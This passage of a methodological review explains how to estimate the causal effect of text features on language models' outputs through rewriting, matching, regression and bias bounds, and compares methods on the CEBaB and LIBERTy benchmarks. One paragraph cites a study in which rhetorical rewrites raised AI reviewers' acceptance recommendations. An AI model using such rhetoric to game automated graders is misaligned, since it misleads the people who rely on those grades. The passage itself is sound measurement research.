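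In the same study, models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time. This doesn't contradict the small length effects that Reber and colleagues found, because a preference rate counts a tiny difference in reward as much as a large one. The longer answers may also contain more information. In the published example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise also mentions jogging, cycling and a recommended 30 minutes a day.

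Some evidence suggests that direction independence often fails. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model graded rewrites from 1 to 10. Rewrites produced by direct instructions to add a feature averaged 9.38, while those produced by instructions to remove one averaged 7.97. A rewriting method developed for the study narrowed the gap by raising the averages to 9.60 and 9.32. These grades measure quality, not bias, but a rewriter that is worse at removing features could well make different accidental changes when removing them than when adding them.

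In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), by contrast, opposite rewrites seem to share some unwanted changes. GPT-5.5 rewrote papers to present their evidence more positively or more negatively. One AI reviewer, GPT-5 mini, recommended at least a weak acceptance for 89% of the originals, 98% of the positive rewrites and 92% of the negative ones. The negative rewrites may have done better than the originals because their prose was better. Comparing the two kinds of rewrite with each other, rather than with the originals, would remove that shared gain and leave an effect of about five percentage points.

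### Averaging over several rewriters

A rewriter's habits bias every pair it produces, so using several rewriters can help if their habits differ. For example, three rewriters might give estimates of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 for a true effect of 0.20. Their average, 0.30, is closer to the true effect than the worst estimate, and the analyst can tell from the spread that at least two of the estimates are wrong. Varying one rewriter's instructions works the same way but probably gives less variety.

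Averaging can't remove an unwanted change that all the rewriters make. If they all correct typos, the single-rewrite estimates could agree closely and still be wrong. Double rewriting corrects for these shared changes, so it complements averaging. Studies should report the results for each rewriter separately, because an average would hide whether the estimated effects differ in sign.

### Measuring the unwanted change and adjusting for it

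If the analyst knows that the positive rewrites are longer, regression can estimate how much of the difference in score is due to length. For each pair, let $D_i$ be the score of the positive rewrite minus that of the negative one, and let $L_i$ be the difference in their numbers of words. The analyst fits

$$D_i=\tau+\beta L_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\tau$ is the effect of tone when the two texts have the same length. In the example where double rewriting gave 0.50, suppose half of the positive rewrites are 40 words longer than the negative ones and the rest are 80 words longer. The average differences in score are 0.40 and 0.60, so each word adds 0.005. Extending the line back to a length difference of zero gives the true effect of 0.20. Abadie and Imbens's correction for matched texts uses regression for a similar purpose.

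The correction works only if the difference in length varies between pairs. If every positive rewrite were exactly 60 words longer, no regression could separate length from tone. The example also extrapolates to a difference of zero, although no pair differs by less than 40 words. If the first few extra words matter more than later ones, the estimate will be wrong. Asking the rewriter for some pairs of equal length would make it much more reliable.

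Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2021), explain why randomly assigning texts to readers doesn't solve this problem. They imagine an experiment on whether negative campaign advertisements reduce turnout:

| Advertisement | Share of all advertisements | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative, not about policy | 20% | 40% |
| Not negative, about policy | 40% | 50% |
| Negative, not about policy | 30% | 35% |
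| Negative, about policy | 10% | 39% |

Each person sees a random advertisement, so the people who see negative advertisements are comparable to those who don't. But the negative advertisements are less often about policy, and policy advertisements raise turnout. Average turnout is 10.7 percentage points lower for the negative advertisements, while the true effect of negativity is −8 points. The difference is −11 points among policy advertisements and −5 among the others, and averaging the two gives the true effect of −8.

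This weakness is common in published work. Fong and Grimmer reviewed text-based studies from two leading political science journals, including 29 survey experiments. In 66% of these experiments, another feature of the text could have caused the estimated effect, and 97% used only one text per condition. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts per condition, so that researchers can measure other features afterwards and adjust for them. They also note that everything that could confound the comparison is in the text, so researchers can go back and measure any feature they think of, whereas in most other observational research important variables may be missing from the data.

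### Adjusting away part of the effect

Fong and Grimmer advise adjusting first for features that are common and likely to affect the outcome, and leaving out features that the treatment changes. Their example of a feature to leave out is the tone of a negative advertisement, because adjusting for tone would remove part of what makes the advertisement negative.

An analyst estimating the total effect of a milder cough could make the same mistake. If the rewrites sometimes removed the sore throat and the analyst added that removal to the regression as an unwanted change, the result would be the direct effect, −20 points, instead of the total effect, −24.

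Regression can still help if the rewriter removes the sore throat too often. The analyst can estimate how much removing it changes the output (−10 points here) and multiply that by the share of patients whose throat really would improve (40%). Adding the result to the direct effect of −20 gives −24. The 40% has to come from medical knowledge, because the rewrites only show how often the rewriter removed the sore throat.

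### Learning what to adjust for

Listing features by hand will miss some, so several methods learn them from the texts. Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, proposed a statistical model that discovers features of a text and estimates their effects together. A feature found this way may appear to matter only because of chance patterns in the data. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2022) recommends finding the features in one part of the sample and estimating their effects in the other.

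Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the researcher knows the target concept but not the other features to adjust for. They have an open language model write each text, or repeat an existing one word for word, and save the model's internal representation of it, which for Llama 3 is 4,096 numbers. Adjusting for all of these numbers would leave no overlap between texts with and without the target concept, because the numbers also reveal whether the concept is present.

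The researchers therefore train a network to compress the numbers into a summary that predicts the outcome, with separate predictions for texts that have the concept and texts that lack it. Because the predictions are already separated this way, the summary doesn't need to include whether the text has the concept. The researchers then use the summary to estimate the probability that a text has the concept, and combine this with the outcome predictions in a doubly robust estimate.

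The main assumption is *separability*, meaning that the target concept and the other relevant features can vary independently. In simulations with 4,000 invented politicians' biographies, Imai and Nakamura used military background as the target concept and the topic and sentiment of the text as confounders. Their method had little bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should. When the target concept and the confounder were two topics that shared words such as "college" and "political", every method they tried failed. Estimated probabilities very close to 0 or 1 can be a sign of this problem.

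They also analysed 5,291 ratings of real candidates' biographies on a scale from 0 to 100. Their method estimated that a military background raises the rating by 4.9 points (confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two earlier methods based on BERT gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7. An effect of 45.7 points is implausible on a 100-point scale, but the true effect is unknown, and only 7% of the biographies mentioned military service. The three results mostly show how much the estimate depends on the choice of adjustment.

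In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate texts by strengthening one feature inside a language model as it writes. They expect this to change related features too, so they adjust for an embedding of the finished text. To stop the embedding from revealing the target concept, they subtract the part of each dimension that the concept predicts.

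That subtraction can remove the difference the analyst wants to correct. If positive texts are 60 words longer on average, the concept predicts those 60 words. Subtracting them leaves a length variable with the same average in both groups, and a linear regression on that variable would still give 0.50 in the example above. In Feldman and colleagues' simulations, the method produced substantially less bias than using the full embedding. But the simulations don't test this case, because their outcomes were built from the embeddings after subtraction.

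### How large could the remaining bias be?

An analyst who can't measure every unwanted change can still ask how large its effect could be. Feldman and colleagues prove a simple limit,

$$|\text{bias}|\le 2L\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the off-target difference that remains between the two groups after adjustment and $L$ is the most that one unit of this difference can change the expected score. If only length matters, the groups still differ by 10 words and each word changes the score by at most 0.005, the bias is at most 0.10. When the subtraction leaves a 60-word gap uncorrected, the limit rises to 0.60. The formula therefore allows for the problem, but only if the analyst knows the gap is there.

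Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, offer a limit for features that nobody has measured. They estimate the effect of one attribute while giving the rest of the text the same distribution in both groups, and show that

$$|\text{bias}|\le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the measured features, and $\nu$ is the typical size of the weights that balance the groups. If the measured features don't help predict the target concept and its two values are equally common, $\nu$ is 2. It rises to 3.3 if the features predict the concept with 90% certainty, and to 10 with 99%. The analyst chooses $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to represent how strongly the unmeasured features could be related to the outcome and to the concept.

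Suppose the estimate is 0.20, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\nu$ is 2. If $C_Y$ and $C_D$ are both 0.3, the bias is at most 0.09 and the effect lies between 0.11 and 0.29, leaving aside random error. If both are 0.5, the bias could be as large as 0.25, so even the sign is uncertain.

The formula also shows why adding features to the adjustment doesn't always help. Extra features help predict the outcome, which lowers $\sigma$, but they usually help predict the concept too, which raises $\nu$. When Lin and colleagues simulated votes for Amazon reviews, increasing the number of word categories in the adjustment from two to nine brought the estimates closer to the truth. With other data, the larger weights could outweigh the benefit.

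To choose realistic values for $C_Y$ and $C_D$, the analyst can leave out a feature known to matter and measure how much worse the predictions become. Lin and colleagues did this with Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial provided a reference. For one way of describing the posts, the estimated advantage of tirzepatide over semaglutide remained positive even if the missing information mattered as much as the drug names, body weights and words about gain and loss that they had masked. However, the limit covers only bias, and the ordinary confidence intervals were wide enough to include both the trial's result and zero.

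### Changing only the concept inside a model

Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes to prevent off-target changes instead of subtracting them later. A pretrained model turns each text into a list of numbers $h$. From pairs of texts that differ mainly in one concept, the analyst finds the few directions in which the numbers usually change, and splits every text's numbers into two parts:

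$$h=Uz+r$$

The columns of $U$ are the concept's directions, $z$ is the text's position along them, and $r$ is everything else. Changing $z$ while keeping $r$ fixed should change only the concept. The analyst can then convert the new $z$ and the original $r$ back into text, but this may introduce further changes.

The directions depend on the quality of the pairs used to find them. If every positive text is longer than its negative partner, the directions will capture length as well as positivity. Sood therefore recommends checking whether movement along the directions correlates with changes in length, topic or other features. Other checks test whether a few directions account for most of the change, and whether different halves of the data produce the same directions. If the checks fail, the right conclusion is that this model has no clean set of directions for the concept. Even if they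 pass, the result describes only the effect of moving along these directions in one model, and another model might represent the concept differently.

Shin and Sala also use pairs of rewrites to find directions that capture how AI graders respond to style. They prove that imperfect rewrites cause limited error in these directions if the accidental effects are small relative to the intended change in style. A large accidental effect could be mistaken for a style direction.

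### Which correction for which flaw?

The choice depends on what the checks found:

| Known flaw | Correction | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The rewriter makes the same accidental change in both directions | Compare two successive rewrites | Each rewrite leaves similar accidental features, whose effect adds to that of the concept |
| Each rewrite polishes the text further | Compare a rewrite with a rephrasing that keeps the concept | The rewriter polishes both equally |
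| Rewrites in one direction are longer, or differ in another measurable way | Regression on the difference | The difference varies between pairs and isn't a mediator |
| Each rewriter has its own habits | Average over rewriters | The habits roughly balance |
| Existing texts differ in many unlisted ways | Adjust for a learned summary of the text | The concept can vary separately from the rest |
| An important feature can't be measured | Report a limit on the bias | The analyst can judge how strong the feature might be |

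A study may need more than one correction. With the rewriter that fixes typos and lengthens positive texts, double rewriting removes the error from spelling, and regression on length removes the remaining error of 0.30. The paraphrase baseline can then show whether an edit changes the output more than harmless rewording does.

Other flaws require a better rewriting instruction. If making an answer negative also makes it wrong, as with the criminal justice degree, a second rewrite reverses both changes, and regression can't separate their effects when every negative answer is wrong. The analyst should instead tell the rewriter to change the writer's attitude without changing the facts, and exclude texts for which this is impossible.

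## Testing the methods against known effects

Rewriting and matching can give different estimates for the same model, and comparing the estimates doesn't show which is closer to the truth. To judge a method, researchers need cases where they know the true effect. Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of starting a text with a vowel, which should be almost zero. For concepts that do matter, researchers usually compare against human-edited texts, which are also imperfect.

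If the true effect is $\tau$, the method's estimate is $\tau+e$ and the reference gives $\tau+r$, then the measured error is

$$(\tau+e)-(\tau+r)=e-r$$

Suppose making the tone positive raises a score by 0.20, but human editors who change the tone also tidy the prose, which adds another 0.10. Measured against their edits, a perfect rewriter, which changes only the tone, has an error of 0.10, while a rewriter that also tidies the prose in the same way has an error of zero.

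### Two ways to score a method

The models in these tests give a probability for each possible answer, so an effect is a list of changes in those probabilities. For example, adding a certificate to a CV might lower the probability of "not recommended" by 0.20, leave "potential hire" unchanged and raise "recommended" by 0.20. The effect is then (−0.20, 0, 0.20).

Abraham and colleagues compare an estimated effect $\hat a$ with the reference effect $a$ using three distances:

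$$\text{cosine: }1-\frac{a\cdot\hat a}{\|a\|\,\|\hat a\|}\qquad \text{L2: }\|a-\hat a\|\qquad \text{norm difference: }\big|\,\|a\|-\|\hat a\|\,\big|$$

The cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and L2 depends on both. Toker and colleagues call the mean of the three the *error distance*, and the average errors that Gat and colleagues report are the same kind of mean. Here is how three estimates of the certificate's effect would score:

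| Estimate | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference | Error distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.10, 0, 0.10), half the true size | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| (0.20, 0, −0.20), the wrong direction | 2 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.86 |
| (0, 0, 0), no effect | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

The cosine distance is undefined for an estimate of zero, and the last row counts it as 1.

The error distance can also be large when both the true and estimated effects are negligible. For example, it would be 0.68 if the true effect were (−0.01, 0, 0.01) and the estimate were (0.01, 0, −0.01).

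The other measure, the order score, checks whether a method ranks two changes correctly for a particular text. With $m$ possible answers, it is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(a_{1k}-a_{2k})=\operatorname{sign}(\hat a_{1k}-\hat a_{2k})\big]$$

where $a_{1k}$ and $a_{2k}$ are the reference effects of the two changes on the probability of answer $k$. Suppose a doctorate raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.15 and a certificate raises it by 0.05. A method that estimates 0.30 and 0.02 gets the order right for that answer, despite the large errors. Guessing at random would score about 0.5 if there were no ties. A pair of effects that differ by 0.001 counts as much as a pair that differ by 0.3.

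### A simple baseline on CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues used the human edits in CEBaB, the restaurant benchmark, to test seven methods. The simplest, matching on labels, picks a random unedited review with the labels the counterfactual should have.

The other methods included S-Learner, a regression that predicts the model's output from the concept labels, and the difference between group averages. TCAV and ConceptSHAP measure how strongly the output depends on a concept's direction in the model's internal representation. CausaLM and INLP remove the concept from the representation.

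For a BERT model that predicts star ratings, the baseline, which uses a randomly chosen review, was the best method overall at capturing both the direction and the size of the effects. INLP tied with it on cosine distance. INLP and S-Learner were the only other methods to achieve the best result on any measure.

The methods didn't all have the same information, though. The baseline used predicted labels for every concept, and both it and S-Learner were told the new value. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM had neither. CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, but the test also included changes from negative to positive. The results show that a text with the right labels is a strong baseline, but they are weaker evidence of how the other methods would do on the questions they were designed for.

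### Rewriting against matching on CEBaB

A year later, Gat and colleagues compared rewriting with matching on the same data. They averaged the error over 24 concept changes and five models, from DistilBERT to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. With one counterfactual per text, rewriting had an average error of 0.28 to 0.32, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method. Rewriting did better for all five models.

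T5, the small model trained on CEBaB's human edits, was the best rewriter, but ChatGPT came close even without examples in its prompt. As with Wu and colleagues' causal proxy models, part of T5's lead may come from learning the editors' habits.

For their second test, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite tweets to change the writer's apparent age, gender or job. ChatGPT's rewrites had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. The researchers caution that the reference was also machine-written.

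For one of the two models tested, rewriting was much better at getting the size of the effect right than its direction. A single rewrite had an L2 distance of 0.22, compared with 0.57 for a random match, but their cosine distances were closer, at 0.74 and 0.85. The concepts had only weak effects on this model, and a lightly edited tweet usually changes the output only a little, so a rewrite could score well on size without changing the concept properly.

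### How LIBERTy produces a known effect

Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy, an artificial benchmark that doesn't depend on human editing. They specified the whole process that generates its data, so they could rerun it with one concept changed.

The process starts with a causal graph and an equation for each concept. In the CV dataset, for instance, an applicant's education is

$$E=\operatorname{round}\big(0.4\,(R+A+G)+\varepsilon_E\big)$$

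with the result limited to the range from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). $G$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, $A$ is an age group from 0 to 2, and $R$ is 0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for White and 3 for Asian applicants. The random term $\varepsilon_E$ represents everything else that affects a person's education.

Each text also gets a randomly chosen persona and template. In the CV data, the persona includes a reason for choosing the career and a family anecdote, and the template is an outline based on a real personal statement. GPT-4o receives the concept values, the persona and the template, but not the graph, and writes the text at temperature zero. This setting is meant to make the same inputs always give the same text, so that no random choice of words goes unrecorded. The personas and templates provide the variety that would otherwise be missing.

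To make a *structural counterfactual*, the researchers change the target concept, keep the persona, the template and all the random terms the same, and recalculate every concept that depends on the target. GPT-4o then writes the text again from the new values.

A White woman aged 33 to 44 with a random term of 0 has an education value of 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If she were a man, the value would be 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's. With a random term of 0.4, the two values would be 1.6 and 2.0, so she would have a master's either way. The process therefore determines whether each applicant's mediator changes, which a rewriter can only guess.

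There are three datasets:

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interview with a nurse | no violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease | request for medical advice | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CVs | personal statement | three levels of suitability | 998 |

The researchers trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on 1,500 texts from each dataset, and prompted Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o to do the tasks without further training. They then compared several ways of explaining the five models' predictions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, produced the rewrites.

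### The ranking reverses

On LIBERTy, the rewrites had an average error distance of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. The table gives the error distances by dataset and the order score averaged over all three:

| Method | Violence | Disease | CVs | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's rewrites | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Match with the same predicted labels | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
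| Match with the most similar predicted label probabilities | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Closest match in a general-purpose embedding | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Closest match in an embedding trained to predict the outcome | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Always estimating zero (approximate) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 | – |

The last row is a rough calculation from the average effect sizes that Toker and colleagues publish, not one of the methods tested. It again counts the undefined cosine distance as 1. By this measure, the rewrites were useful for the interviews, barely better than nothing for the CVs and worse than nothing for the disease texts.

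In the disease result for Llama 3.1, the rewrites had an order score of 0.10, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Noisy edits would bring the score closer to 0.5. Many rewrites may have left the output unchanged, with the ties counted as errors, or the edits may have consistently pushed the output the wrong way. Someone should read those rewrites before concluding that rewriting works badly on such texts.

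The winning method's success is also puzzling. It searches for texts that DeBERTa represents similarly after being trained to predict the outcome. On CEBaB, a method of this kind was no better than a random match, probably because it pairs texts with similar predictions and so estimates effects close to zero. But on LIBERTy's interviews, the winning method's error for the DeBERTa model was only 0.11, although estimating zero would give an L2 distance alone of more than 0.4.

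Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task produces more meaningful neighbours, but this doesn't explain why the same idea failed on CEBaB. Part of the success may come from using the same kind of model for the search and the prediction. The method's average error was 0.16 for DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o. Until someone explains or reproduces the result, the methods that match on predicted labels are a safer comparison. They also beat the rewrites on all three datasets, but by a smaller margin.

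### Does the prompt explain it?

Toker and colleagues tried four rewriting prompts on the CV data with the three trained models:

| Prompt | Error distance | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Only Change: change the target and leave the rest alone | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All: list all the concepts | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders: name the confounders and keep them fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders: also name the mediators, which may change | 0.57 | 0.54 |

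The paper calls the last prompt the best and uses it in all the other experiments. But Fix All has the better average on both measures.

The wording of Fix All doesn't support the conclusion that rewriters do better when they hold everything else fixed. Fix All is described as keeping all other concepts fixed, but the prompt in the appendix includes the caveat that some of them "may require adjustments to maintain logical consistency". The rewriter was apparently free to change the mediators, but had to work out which concepts they were.

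The choice of prompt can't explain the reversal. Even with the Fix All prompt, the error is 0.54, well above the average of about 0.40 for matching on predicted labels with the same data and models.

### Why did matching win this time?

Toker and colleagues think the earlier success of rewriting came from imitation. Both the people and the language models in the CEBaB tests started with a short review and changed as little as possible, so their edits were similar. T5's narrow win after training on human edits is consistent with this. But imitation only explains why CEBaB might have made rewriting look too good, not why rewriting did worse than matching on LIBERTy.

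Another possibility is that the two approaches estimated different effects. LIBERTy's reference is a total effect, since every mediator can change, while an edited text often gives something closer to a direct effect. This probably matters in the CV data, where gender influences suitability only through education and the variables education affects. A rewriter that changes "woman" to "man" but leaves the degree alone will miss the part of gender's effect that passes through the degree.

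Two results suggest that this isn't the main reason. In the disease data, five of the seven symptoms don't influence any other symptom, so their total and direct effects are the same, yet rewriting did worst on that dataset. Matching on predicted labels also holds the mediators fixed, because it selects a text with the same values for every other concept. It should have the same problem, but it did better than rewriting on all three datasets.

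The matching methods had an advantage in their data. GPT-4o wrote both their candidate texts and the reference texts through the same process. The researchers also had 500 labelled texts from each dataset, enough to train concept classifiers with an accuracy of 90% to 96%. Gemini had to edit each text without information about, for example, how GPT-4o distinguishes a "slight" fever from a "strong" one. The matching methods also averaged over three texts, which reduces random error, while the paper mentions no averaging for the rewrites.

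This advantage may be smaller in practice. A large collection of real reviews does come from the right process, but the reviews differ in many ways that no label covers. Good matches are easier to find among LIBERTy's texts, which vary only in a few known concepts, a persona, a template and GPT-4o's wording.

The rewriter's age could also matter, although ChatGPT did well on CEBaB in 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro is newer. LIBERTy is a harder task than CEBaB because its texts average more than 300 words and a symptom may affect what the writer says about work, hobbies and family. A rewriter that changes only the sentence naming the symptom leaves the other clues in place. A stronger model might find them all, but it still couldn't infer that being a man adds exactly 0.4 to the education formula.

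When GPT-4o judged the CVs, the rewrites had a lower error (0.43) than the best match (0.50), although matching still had the better order score. The reversal therefore depends on the model as well as the texts.

New experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could rerun LIBERTy's process with the mediators held at their original values, which would give a reference for the direct effect. They could also show the rewriter some labelled texts from the process and average over three rewrites, as the matching methods did. If rewriting then performed as well as matching, the information available to each method would probably explain the gap.

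### How good is LIBERTy's own reference?

LIBERTy's counterfactuals are exact only for its own process, which includes GPT-4o's writing habits. In one published pair, the only concept that changes is an applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium. The new statement also says she has led teams and increased client engagement, which the original does not mention. A model that gives weight to leadership would rate her higher. LIBERTy counts the higher rating as an effect of her socioeconomic status, but an analyst would probably call the added experience an off-target change.

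A pair from the disease data has a different flaw. The counterfactual patient should no longer feel weak, but the new text says she finds it "difficult to keep up with" her niece and nephew. If GPT-4o leaves such signs of weakness in the reference, a rewriter that removes all of them may get a worse score.

Thirteen people who checked samples of the data found 100% of the intended concept values in the disease texts and 97.9% in the interviews, but only 84.7% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details. If a statement never reveals the applicant's background, changing that background can affect a model only through incidental changes in the text. The readers also rated the CV counterfactuals the least plausible, at an average of 4.07 out of 5, compared with more than 4.6 for the other two datasets.

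The graphs and equations are also assumptions. Toker and colleagues based them on medical studies, a survey of nurses and employment statistics, but invented the exact numbers. They argue that this doesn't matter because the benchmark tests whether a method can explain a model, not whether the process is realistic. That is a good defence of the reference effects, but a less convincing reason to expect the methods to rank the same way on real texts. A rewriter relies on what it has learned about the world, which helps if the texts follow the same patterns and hurts if they follow an invented formula.

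### Have newer rewriters done better?

Later studies have used newer rewriters, but mostly to measure other things. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b to edit LIBERTy's disease texts. The study kept an edit only if the target concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed, and it retried failed edits up to five times. But the model that wrote the edits also judged which concepts had changed. The study used the edits to map how each model links concepts and did not compare the effects to LIBERTy's reference.

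In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-5-mini wrote the rewrites for 50 pairs of responses and was also one of the two models that graded the rewrites. The grades measure the quality of the rewrites, not the error in an estimated effect.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at editing a text so that their own answer changed, but their edits weren't necessarily closer to the original. If this also holds for rewriting texts to estimate effects, larger models may change the target concept more reliably but still make unnecessary changes elsewhere.

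*Would this change your answer?* (2026) avoids needing an exact counterfactual by testing claims about specific edits instead of concepts. One claim is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes how often a model misstates the function's range. The researchers make that edit and measure the result. They count a claim as true if the behaviour's frequency changes by at least 50 percentage points in either direction, and as false if it changes by at most 15. This gives a reliable answer about those particular words, but it can't show whether a set of edits correctly represents a broader concept such as politeness.

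None of these four studies tests whether a newer rewriter would outperform matching on the LIBERTy benchmark. The benchmark is public and has only 3,247 pairs, so rewriting them with a current model would be inexpensive.
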